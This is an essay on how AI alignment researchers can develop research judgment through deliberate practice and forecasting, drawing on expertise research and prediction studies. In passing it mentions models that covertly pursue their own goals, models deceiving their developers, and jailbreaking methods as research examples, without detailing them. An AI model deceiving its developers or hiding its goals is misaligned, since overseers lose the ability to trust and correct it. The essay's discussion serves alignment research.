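# Deliberate practice for developing research judgment in AI alignment

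## What is research judgment, and why is it slow to learn in alignment?

Research judgment, which most researchers call research taste, is the ability to make good decisions in open-ended research before anyone knows how the work will turn out. It shows in the choice of a problem and just as much in smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next or whether an odd result deserves a second look. It is separate from technical skill, since a person can write clean code and train models successfully but still spend a year on a question whose answer nobody needs.

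Small differences in judgment can lead to large differences in results. Suppose a project depends on four decisions in a row and fails if any of them is wrong. A researcher who gets each decision right 80% of the time will succeed in about 41% of such projects (0.8⁴), while one who gets each right 60% of the time will succeed in about 13%. Real projects fail less often than this because people notice mistakes and correct them, but that takes time.

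AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including future systems far more capable than today's, act as the people responsible for them intend. Alignment researchers need judgment as much as other scientists do, and they probably find it harder to acquire. Some of the difficulty is common to all research, and some comes from alignment's subject matter.

### A narrow sense and a broad one

Chris Olah, a neural network researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, used the term "taste" narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a blog post he marked as a rough note. He meant roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses the term similarly. It applies it to the early choice of which branch, limitation or extension of existing work to pursue, when there is no reliable short-term objective to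 guide the choice.

Neel Nanda, who works on the same kind of research at Google DeepMind, defines taste far more broadly, to cover every ambiguous decision at any stage of a project. These decisions include choosing the problem, telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that will cleanly separate two hypotheses, and working out which claim from a set of messy findings is worth telling people about. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also defines taste broadly, as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results.

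Nanda defines research judgment this broadly because he thinks it is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one facet often helps with the others. This is his opinion from experience. If he is right, a learner can practise on small decisions and get somewhat better at large ones too. Otherwise, someone could become excellent at designing experiments without getting any better at choosing what to study.

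Nanda breaks the ability into four parts. *Intuition* is the quick feeling that a direction is promising, or that an explanation is too neat. People usually mean this when they talk about taste, and *Research Taste*, a short Alignment Forum wiki entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines the term as intuition alone. A *conceptual framework* is explicit knowledge that a researcher can reason with. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, this includes knowing how a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) carries information from layer to layer, and what each technique for examining it can and can't reveal. A researcher can use this framework to explain why a hunch feels right, or to overrule it. The *strategic picture* is an understanding of which problems matter, what other people have tried, and, for someone motivated by safety,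 how a result would lead to better outcomes from advanced AI.

*Conviction*, a belief in one's direction strong enough to survive setbacks, seems less a part of judgment than a condition for doing enough research to acquire it. Nanda includes it because it helps people get through the messy middle of a project. He warns that people generally reach conviction long before they have correct intuitions, and he advises adopting a confident attitude while working but regularly stepping back to doubt it.

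### Tactical and strategic judgment

For practice, how soon a decision gets feedback matters more than how it is classified. Tactical judgments, about single experiments and results, get feedback within hours or days, while strategic judgments, about which problem or agenda to pursue, take months or years.

Research on sparse autoencoders supplies an example of each. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of "features", only a few of them active at once. Researchers hope each feature will match something a person can recognise. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn recall a tactical misjudgment from their own work. They were studying a change to sparse autoencoder training called tanh regularisation, and the summary statistics looked very promising. When they later inspected the features themselves,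 they found that the statistics were misleading. This was a small decision about how far to trust a metric before looking at the data behind it, and looking at the data settled it.

Whether to work on sparse autoencoders at all was a strategic question. In April, Nanda (2024) listed his team's two main goals in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing further basic science on them. The team later tried using them to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity directly, and that the team would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the moment. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025)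 found much the same on other tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where early results looked good but simple baselines turned out to match them. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that promising results misled them at first and that they had really wanted the method to win.

So the bet did get a result, but the result is hard to learn from. Kantamneni and colleagues leave open that sparse autoencoders may prove useful elsewhere, and the bet may have been sensible given what anybody knew in early 2024. Calling it bad because of later results would be outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it.

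### A few verdicts a year

Olah argues that research taste is hard to develop because finding out whether an idea is good requires carrying it out. That often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. Most of the exercises in *Research Taste Exercises* collect proxy feedback, which takes less time to get than the true outcome of an idea. In the first exercise, for instance, the learner writes down a list of research ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ones where they still disagree after reflection. Olah concedes that such feedback is generally worse than what comes from executing the idea, but the learner gets orders of magnitude more of it.

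A researcher who finishes two projects a year gets only two chances a year to learn from a finished project whether their judgment was right. If they also write down a forecast for three experiments a week, they can check 150 forecasts over fifty working weeks.

Researchers learn the outcomes of so few projects that it is hard to tell whether their judgment is any good. Suppose typical researchers succeed with 30% of their projects and an excellent one succeeds with 50%. After five years and ten projects, the excellent researcher can expect five successes, but a typical researcher will reach five or more by luck about 15% of the time. With 150 projects, the expected counts would be 75 and 45, and a typical researcher would almost never reach 75 by luck.

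The comparison overstates the value of the forecasts, because each one tests only whether an experiment came out as expected, not whether the project was worth doing. How much the 150 forecasts teach about judging the two projects depends on whether Nanda is right that judgment is a general skill. A mentor's rating may also be wrong. Olah's post quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who traced most of his research errors to listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but also warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere tend not to offer advice.

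Nanda reaches a similar diagnosis by comparing the development of research judgment to training a neural network. A beginner's intuition, like an untrained network, starts out poor and needs plenty of varied, high-quality data to improve. Research produces data slowly, so a learner can look for more data or try to learn more from each data point. A mentor's answers are like labelled examples, the kind a network learns from fastest. Doing research oneself is more like reinforcement learning, where the reward comes late and depends on a long series of choices. Published papers are a dataset that someone else has already collected, though a biased one, since failures are seldom published. To learn more from each data point, Nanda suggests writing down a prediction before finding out the answer, then asking whether luck, execution or judgment explains the result.

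Unlike a network in training, which always receives a score, a researcher may finish a project and have no way to find out how well they did. This difference matters a good deal for alignment.

### No answer key for future systems

In most empirical machine learning, researchers know what a good result looks like. They train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) contrast this cycle with alignment research. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where success can be verified and experts agree about it, to fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may differ. They argue that alignment has more than its share of fuzzy tasks because the true feedback signal, whether a deployed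 model takes a misaligned action, is unavailable. Nobody can safely give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm. Alignment researchers instead work with stand-ins (behavioural tests, readings of a model's internal activity, trials on weaker and safer models) and then judge what the results imply for the system they care about.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) observe in *TASTE* that research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, with no ground truth to evaluate the work against. Evaluation therefore often falls back on the opinions of researchers, who frequently disagree. For example, someone who develops a method for catching models that covertly pursue their own goals can learn fairly soon whether it works on a present-day model they have deliberately trained to misbehave. But whether the project was a good choice depends on whether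 the method would catch a much more capable system, and no experiment they can run today will answer that.

Other sciences survive a lot of bad individual judgment because later work corrects it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon it, and the mistake harmed no one in the meantime. In alignment, the release of a misaligned system could be what exposes a mistaken assessment. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about research by AI agents, but they say humans make such errors too. They think human judgment is systematically flawed in tasks such as steering a body of research, which requires strategic judgment about whether individual directions are worth pursuing.

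Some alignment problems do give researchers clear feedback, however. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and researchers working on problems like these get numerical results, as in other machine learning. The paper acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and it does not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods from what he calls conceptual alignment research, where neither is enough. In his view, a lot of alignment research is comparable to ordinary biology, physics or computer science, fields in which human evaluation has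 a decent track record.

The extra difficulty of alignment therefore seems to lie mainly in strategic judgment. A researcher can often learn within days whether an experiment was well designed, but may not find out in a whole career whether the agenda behind it was valuable. Tactical feedback can also mislead, at least in interpretability. Olah and Jermyn stress that the field has no established paradigm or agreed measures, so a quick result may still measure the wrong thing.

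### Practice, and how to score it

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues introduced the term deliberate practice in 1993, in a study of students at a music academy. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, sets out five criteria:

- The task is well defined, with a clear goal that the learner understands.
- The learner can perform it alone.
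- Each attempt brings immediate feedback that the learner can act on.
- The learner can repeat the same task or similar ones.
- A teacher designs and guides the practice for that particular person.

Ericsson calls practice purposeful when it meets every criterion except the one about the teacher. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) adds the term naive practice for merely engaging in an activity, such as playing tennis with friends or doing one's job as the demands come in. By that standard, most ordinary research is naive practice.

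Not everyone accepts that deliberate practice requires a teacher. Macnamara and Maitra point out in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* that the 1993 study measured hours of "practice alone", with no indication that the students were to count only practice a teacher had designed. A looser definition is more useful for research, since few people have a teacher who will plan their exercises. Under this definition, deliberate practice means exercises that aim to improve one component of a skill, which the learner repeats with feedback and at the edge of their present ability. Forecasting the result of tomorrow's experiment meets this definition quite easily, but choosing a research agenda does not, because the feedback takes years and nobody gets to repeat the choice very often.

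Ericsson warns that motivated students of an experienced Tarot reader may practise everything their teacher assigns and still be very unlikely to get better at predicting their clients' futures. The feedback has to carry information about what the learner wants to get right.

An advantage of forecasts is that researchers can score them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated researcher gives each of a hundred experiments a 70% chance of working, about seventy will work. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts for the US Weather Bureau. When the forecast probability was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The forecaster was overconfident, and Brier's table of the results showed which probabilities to adjust.

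Calibration by itself is cheap. If 30% of the experiments in some line of work succeed, a person who answers "30%" every time has perfect calibration and is no help at all in choosing between experiments. The Brier score takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell one case from another. It is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double.)

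Suppose a researcher gives three experiments probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of working, and only the first one works. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and their average gives a score of about 0.16, where lower is better. Answering 0.5 each time would have scored 0.25, and answering one third each time, which is the base rate (how often the outcome occurs in a class of similar cases), would have scored about 0.22. The researcher did better than either, although most of the error came from the 0.6 forecast, and three forecasts are far too few to conclude anything about skill.

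Forecasters also can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If an experiment has a chance q of working and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% but writes down 100% should expect a score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for writing down 70%.

Strategic choices seldom allow such tidy scoring, and the practices that researchers have tried or proposed differ in how they get round that:

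- forecasting results before running experiments
- doing many short projects in place of a few long ones
- keeping research logs, and writing retrospectives that compare the decisions in a finished project with what the researcher knew at the time
- backtests, in which a learner judges past alignment research before looking up how it turned out
- studying strong researchers through interviews, mentoring and recordings of them thinking aloud as they work
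- writing proposals and criticising other people's work
- practising against language models

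## Can practice improve judgment when feedback is slow and noisy?

Most of the evidence on deliberate practice comes from music, chess and sport, where performers find out within seconds or hours how an attempt went. Ericsson and his critics agree that people get better with practice, but they disagree about how much of the gap between good and excellent performers it explains. Neither side has much data on work that resembles research. Psychologists who study professional intuition address this question more directly, because they ask which kinds of work allow people to develop good judgment.

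### Three groups of violinists

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared three groups of ten violin students in West Berlin. Professors at the city's music academy picked out the best students (those with a chance of an international solo career) and others who were good but not at that level. The third group came from the music education department and would most likely become teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin, kept a diary for a week, and rated 22 activities for their relevance to playing better. Of the 30 students, 27 gave practising alone the highest rating.

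By the age of 18, the best students had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged professionals from two Berlin orchestras estimated that they had practised almost as much as the best students by that age, averaging 7,336 hours. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that how much people practise largely accounts for differences in how well they eventually perform. They gave innate ability hardly any direct role, apart from traits like height in some sports.

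All these totals depend on memory. When the students estimated their current weekly practice, they gave figures about five hours higher than their diaries showed, though all three groups overestimated by similar amounts. More seriously, the psychologists compared people who already differed in skill, so they couldn't show that practice had caused the difference. Children who learn quickly may enjoy practising more, or attract better teachers, and so build up more hours.

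The paper also explains why experience alone often fails to improve people, which applies more directly to research. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches, one or two of which might test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter gets several hundred chances to work on it. People doing a job also tend to stick to methods they trust, because mistakes can have serious consequences. Ericsson and colleagues describe experienced Morse code operators who had stopped improving but got much faster once a promotion depended on it.

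A research project, like a baseball game, gives people few chances to practice any one skill. Someone who is poor at designing control experiments may design only a few in six months, each time under pressure to finish the paper.

### How much does practice explain?

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between accumulated hours of deliberate practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring it shows that practice explains 12% of the variance in performance, though that share differed a lot between domains.

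| Domain | Correlation | Variance explained | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.51 | 26% | 11 |
| Music | 0.46 | 21% | 28 |
| Sports | 0.42 | 18% | 60 |
| Education | 0.21 | 4% | 51 |
| Professions | 0.05 | less than 1% | 7 |

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018) later published a *Corrigendum*, and papers since then cite 14% overall and 23% for music, so the results are much the same.

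The bottom row, which looks discouraging for researchers, comes from only seven estimates and 321 people. A rough calculation from the reported p-value puts the true correlation between about −0.15 and 0.25, so practice might do nothing for professionals or matter about as much as it does in education.

There is better evidence that practice explains less of the variance in performance when an activity is less predictable. Macnamara and colleagues sorted activities by how much the situation can change while a person is acting and how many actions are possible. Practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. Researchers have more time to think than people handling an emergency, but the outcomes of research are hardly more predictable.

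The results also varied with how researchers measured practice. When they interviewed people about their past, practice explained 20% of the variance, compared with 5% when people or computers logged the hours at the time. Logs are presumably more accurate, so some of the strong results may come from good performers remembering or claiming more practice than they did. But the studies that used logs may also have differed in other ways, so this is only a suspicion.

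*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* repeated the violin study in Cleveland with three groups of 13 students. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know that there were groups. By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 8,224 hours, the good ones for 9,844 and the least accomplished for 4,558. Ericsson's theory predicts that the best would have practised more than the good, but the difference between those two groups was well within chance. Practice explained 26% of the variance in skill, compared with 48% in the original study. Totals among the best violinists ranged from 3,978 to 14,664 hours.

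This was still a small study, and the Cleveland students may have been more advanced than those in Berlin, since they had succeeded in many more competitions. The studies could both fit if people need thousands of hours to become very good, but hours don't separate the very good from the best.

Ericsson's main reply was that the critics had pooled the wrong studies. Ericsson and Harwell found that very few of them had measured practice that met all the original criteria. One study of nursing students counted hours in lectures and seminars. Another used athletes' reports of time spent on many activities, including watching their sport on television. State-level athletes watched nearly twice as much as international athletes, who had eight times as many hours of individual coaching. Adding these hours together hides any effect of the coaching. Ericsson (2016) made a similar complaint about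 a related meta-analysis of sport, which left out two estimates of coach-led individual training that correlated with performance at about 0.9.

Ericsson and Harwell then kept only the studies of deliberate practice and of purposeful practice (the same thing without the teacher). In these studies, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after they corrected for measurement error. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for people's recollections of their practice, which means that 40% of the variation in those recollections is error. Dividing 29% by 0.6 gives about 48%, and an allowance for error in measuring performance would account for the rest. If the recollections are more reliable than they assumed, the corrected figure is too high.

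The critics reply that Ericsson has been inconsistent in how he defines deliberate practice. Macnamara and Maitra point to a study of Scrabble players that Ericsson co-wrote and later cited as meeting the criteria for deliberate practice. When the meta-analysis included it, he objected that the same activities violated his definition. Other reanalyses don't settle the dispute either. One from 2018 classed 70 of the pooled studies as deliberate practice and 18 as something else. In *More confusion about deliberate practice*, Hambrick and Macnamara (2024) note that all 18 were education studies, and that the 70 included some whose investigators had said they weren't measuring deliberate practice. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) question whether the theory is testable.

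The variance figures that both sides debate describe differences between people, but someone deciding whether to practise needs to know how much they would improve. If ten researchers each did exactly 200 hours of an exercise and all improved enormously, practice would explain none of the variance among them, because they all did the same amount. Practice can therefore help the person doing it even when the figure is low. A low figure does suggest that practice won't make everyone equally good, and in unpredictable work it may also mean that people learn less from practice.

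### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals can rely on their intuitions. Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgment. Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often see a workable plan at once without comparing options.

Their argument starts from the idea that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the person has learned from earlier cases. This can work only if the environment is regular, so that cues go with particular outcomes. The person must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. If either condition fails, an intuition can be right only by luck. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition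 they had no way to learn.

An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but some ways of playing still win more often than others, and thousands of hands are enough to learn them. Research could be similar, in that a good choice of project might fail more often than it succeeds and still be better than the alternatives. But unlike a poker player, who can play thousands of hands, no researcher gets to choose thousands of projects.

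The two conditions apply to intuition, but a researcher can also judge an idea by working through the reasons for and against it. So when the conditions fail, it makes sense to give hunches less weight and rely more on explicit argument and base rates. The conditions are also hard to check in advance. The usual evidence that an environment has learnable cues is that a person or statistical formula already predicts well in it, and a young field may have no such record.

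James Shanteau's *Competence in Experts* (1992) listed occupations in which studies had found good or poor expert performance. The good list included astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges. The poor list included clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and behavioural researchers. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others.

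Shanteau attributed the difference to the tasks. Experts tend to do well when they judge things instead of human behaviour, face similar problems repeatedly, get feedback, and can break a problem into parts. They do badly when each case is unique and they can't agree on what they are judging. Intelligence and effort don't explain the difference very well, since judges and psychiatrists presumably have plenty of both.

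Alignment researchers do some work of each kind. Someone studying the internal activity of one fixed model can run the same input again and get the same result, which makes their position a bit like a physicist's. Someone predicting whether a future model will deceive its developers is judging behaviour in a case nobody has seen before. The presence of physicists on the good list is only mildly reassuring, because many of the classic psychological studies of physicists gave them textbook problems that had known answers and that somebody else had chosen.

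Misleading feedback can be worse than slow feedback, which at least leaves people aware of what they don't know. Robin Hogarth's *Educating Intuition* (2001) calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful and accurate, so that people get better with experience. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is missing or distorted, and experience can make people confidently wrong. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician with a reputation for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and many of them developed typhoid because he had infected them.

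A milder version of this can mislead researchers. Suppose a well-known researcher favours an agenda, and their support attracts funding and good students. The agenda will then produce more papers than its rivals, and the researcher may take this as proof of good taste. The same can happen to someone working alone who puts twice the effort into the project they believed in from the start.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer refined the distinction in 2015 by separating the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which they use what they have learned. They argued that problems arise when the two don't match. Alignment fits this description well, since researchers learn from today's models but need judgment for future ones.

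### Four alignment tasks

The table below applies Kahneman and Klein's two conditions to four decisions an alignment researcher makes. The entries are rough inferences from how the work goes, not measurements of researchers.

| Task | Regular cues? | Practice with feedback? | How far to trust intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the shape of a plot | Often, with a familiar method and type of model | Several tries a day, with an answer in minutes or hours | Quite far, after a few hundred scored tries |
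| Choosing the next experiment | Some, since certain designs repeatedly give unclear answers | A few choices a week, but no results for the options passed over | Somewhat, and more for rejecting bad designs than for ranking good ones |
| Choosing a project | Weak, as methods and models soon change | One to three a year, with luck and execution mixed in | Not far without explicit reasons |
| Choosing an agenda | Unknown, as the payoff depends on future systems | A handful in a career, perhaps with no final answer | Hardly at all |

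Predicting plots comes closest to the violinist's situation. A researcher about to plot a model's accuracy against the amount of training data can first sketch the curve they expect, then see within minutes whether the actual curve rises smoothly, levels off or jumps. The same few shapes recur, and the reasons for them often apply to the next plot.

Choosing an experiment is harder because the researcher sees only the result of the one they ran. If experiment A is uninformative, they still don't know whether experiment B would have been better. Researchers can address this by sometimes running both when they take little time and compute, even if one looks clearly better. Otherwise, a researcher who always rejects a certain kind of experiment will never find out if they are wrong about it.

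Research projects meet both conditions poorly. A researcher finishes few of them, and after ten years the early ones may concern methods that nobody uses any more. A mentor's opinion can come much sooner, but a learner who practises against it learns to predict the mentor's opinions. Shanteau's point about breaking problems into parts may help more. Whether a project is worthwhile depends partly on smaller questions, such as whether the method will run on the available hardware, whether anyone has already done the project, and whether a negative result would interest other researchers. The researcher can check these within weeks, but the question of how much the whole project matters will remain.

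Researchers get very little feedback from which to develop intuition about agendas. They may still choose one well by arguing carefully about which problems future systems will pose and what would help, but ten years of experience wouldn't be a strong reason to trust their gut feeling over someone else's argument. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often have expertise in some parts of their job and none in others, without noticing where it ends. A researcher who has been right about plots all week will probably trust their intuition too much when judging an agenda.

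### Do scientists choose better problems as they age?

*Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last, or any in between. The study used the publication records of thousands of physicists and counted the citations each paper had received after ten years. It found the same pattern in other disciplines. If scientists learned to pick better problems, one might expect their most important papers to come late in their careers.

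Scientists do tend to publish their most cited paper in the earlier part of their careers, but Sinatra and colleagues explain this by productivity. People write more papers in those years, so they have more chances of a hit. The researchers modelled a paper's citations as

c = Q × p

where p is a random draw that has the same distribution for every scientist, and Q measures how well a particular scientist turns such draws into cited work. Q differed between scientists but stayed roughly constant over each career.

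These results cast doubt on a common piece of evidence for slow learning. Ericsson and colleagues cite figures showing that the 120 most important scientists of the nineteenth century published their first work at an average age of 25.2 and their greatest at 35.4, and they interpret the ten-year gap as preparation. But if a scientist published steadily from 25 to 45 without ever improving, and the greatest work fell at random in that period, it would still appear at age 35 on average.

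The data rule out some kinds of improvement with experience, but they don't show that problem choice fails to improve. If every paper in the second half of a career were twice as likely as an earlier one to become the scientist's most cited, the top paper would fall in the second half two-thirds of the time instead of half. An effect of that size would be obvious across thousands of careers. So either experience adds little to the citations a paper receives, or something else cancels the gain.

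A scientist's top paper could fall at random among their papers even if their judgment improved with experience, because other factors could cancel the effect. A young scientist's supervisor often chooses the problem, so the first few papers may reflect the supervisor's decades of experience. Later, the scientist's own students may choose the problems. Older scientists may also have better judgment but less time for research, or they may have learned to judge a field that has since changed.

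Citations are a poor measure of how well researchers choose problems, because they also depend on how many people work in the area, how well the paper reads and how famous its authors are. In alignment, they could be a very poor guide to a paper's value. A paper showing that a popular approach won't work on more capable systems might save a hundred researchers a year of work each but receive few citations, because those researchers would stop writing about the subject.

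A defender of deliberate practice can also say that these careers contained hardly any of it. Few physicists write down why they chose each problem, compare the reasons with what happened and work on the weakness they find. Ericsson argues in a handbook chapter that doing routine work, even proficiently, may bring no further improvement, so he would expect flat careers from people who simply do research. This reply is fair, and it means the study can't show what deliberate practice would do. But the reply isn't evidence that practice would have helped. The study does undermine the assumption that judgment about problems develops by itself with time.

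### Does judgment carry over?

Most exercises train something other than the decision the learner cares about, so their value depends on transfer, which is whether skill gained on one task improves performance on another. Research on expertise gives little reason to expect much transfer between very different tasks. Ericsson and colleagues report that experts react no faster than other people on general tests of speed, even when they are much faster in their own domain. Experts also have an excellent memory for typical material from their field, but they remember it no better than anyone else when it is rearranged at random. Their advantage seems to come from having learned the patterns of a particular domain.

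Transfer can fail within a field too. Children who are brilliant at mental arithmetic use procedures efficiently, while adult mathematicians become known for insight into the structure of problems. Young musicians win praise mainly for technique and adults for interpretation, and Ericsson and colleagues mention that many child prodigies fail to make this transition.

Nanda thinks that research taste often transfers poorly between fields and can bring counterproductive habits with it. For example, a researcher from mainstream machine learning might be used to treating a higher benchmark score as the result and stop there, when an alignment researcher ought to go on to ask what the score measures. A physicist might expect a neat law and lose patience with a model that does the same job in several messy ways.

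This can be reconciled with Nanda's belief that judgment is a fairly general skill. He makes that claim about different decisions within research, and he attributes the generality to better conceptual frameworks and domain knowledge. Knowing how transformers carry information could help someone design an experiment, interpret its result and choose the next project, but it would be of little use to a biologist. On this view, how much judgment transfers between two tasks depends on how much knowledge they share.

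Some general habits, such as looking for a second explanation or asking how often similar efforts succeed, probably carry over to a new field. Training in probability forecasting works partly by teaching habits like these. But newcomers also need to know the field's facts and past failures to judge which explanations are likely.

Researchers designing their own practice should therefore use exercises that are close to their real decisions, with the same kinds of models, methods and questions. They should also score each skill separately. To find out whether skill at predicting experiments carries over to choosing projects, a researcher would have to test project choice itself, for instance by ranking ten proposals, having someone else run small pilots of all ten, and comparing the ranking with the results. This would take a lot of work, and even the pilots would give only proxy feedback,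 but without some such test the researcher can only assume that the skill carries over.

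## How can research judgment be measured, and how well do researchers score?

To find out whether an exercise works, a researcher needs to score their judgment before and after it. Nobody can observe the true value of a research decision, so economists, psychologists and machine learning researchers have tried substitutes. They have asked people to predict experimental results or which published findings will replicate. They have also compared the choices of people and language models with the later impact of papers and with the choices of experienced researchers.

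### Which idea will work better?

The most direct test is to describe two ideas and have someone predict which will do better in an experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built such a test from conference papers. Each question gives a research goal and two methods from the same paper, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to do things its developers trained it to refuse). The winner is the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

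To get a human score, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with text, and assigned five to each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and the others had read a lot about it. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. The fine-tuned system in the table is a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a search tool for earlier papers. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

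| Judge | Pairs right | Accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% |

These ranges overlap too much to show who was best. The system got seven more pairs right than the experts' vote did. Both judged the same pairs, so the comparison depends on the pairs where they disagreed. If they disagreed on 21, the system was right on 14 and the experts on 7, and 21 flips of a fair coin would give at least 14 heads about 9% of the time. Narrowing the ranges to about five points on either side would take nearly 400 pairs.

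The 60% for the best experts also overstates their skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic by their score on the same pairs. Each topic had nine pairs on average. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best score among them will average about 69%. The experts' answers weren't fully independent, which lowers that figure somewhat, but a score of 60% still gives no reason to think that even the best experts had any skill at this task.

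The majority vote is more informative. If each expert had been right 60% of the time and their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right 68% of the time. The actual result suggests that individual experts had little skill on these pairs, or that many of them made the same mistakes, which voting can't correct. Some evidence points to shared mistakes, since the experts often favored a mathematically complex method over a simpler one that won.

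Individual experts agreed with the majority on their topic 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts toward that majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, only slightly less often than the experts did.

These pairs were probably harder than most. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and their system did worse on them than on the full test of 1,585 pairs, where it scored 77%. Experts might therefore do better than chance on typical pairs. Scoring was also stricter for models, which got no credit if they changed their answer when the order of the two ideas was reversed.

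The system's score on the full test suggests that this task has the regular cues that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs, which matters for anyone hoping to improve. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time before training, and 77% of the time on newer papers after training on past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result from public leaderboards. A much smaller model trained on pairs of methods picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

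Wen and colleagues admit that their system may rely on superficial features. They tested for several, such as a preference for newer or longer ideas, and found only slight biases. They also tried the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, and it got 63.6% right. With so few cases, its accuracy on such projects could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of those ideas, which explains why larger tests of this kind nearly always rely on published papers.

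A score like this measures tactical judgment about which method will do best on metrics someone else chose. Someone could predict the best method in every comparison of jailbreaking methods without knowing whether a safety team should spend a year working on jailbreaks.

### Experts who forecast well together

Experts did much better in a study from behavioural economics. For *Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives, such as earning money for themselves or for a charity. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts the results for three of the conditions and asked them to forecast the average effort in 15 others.

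The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Their worst collective error was expecting a very small payment to discourage people, which it didn't. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with similar experiments didn't predict who would forecast well.

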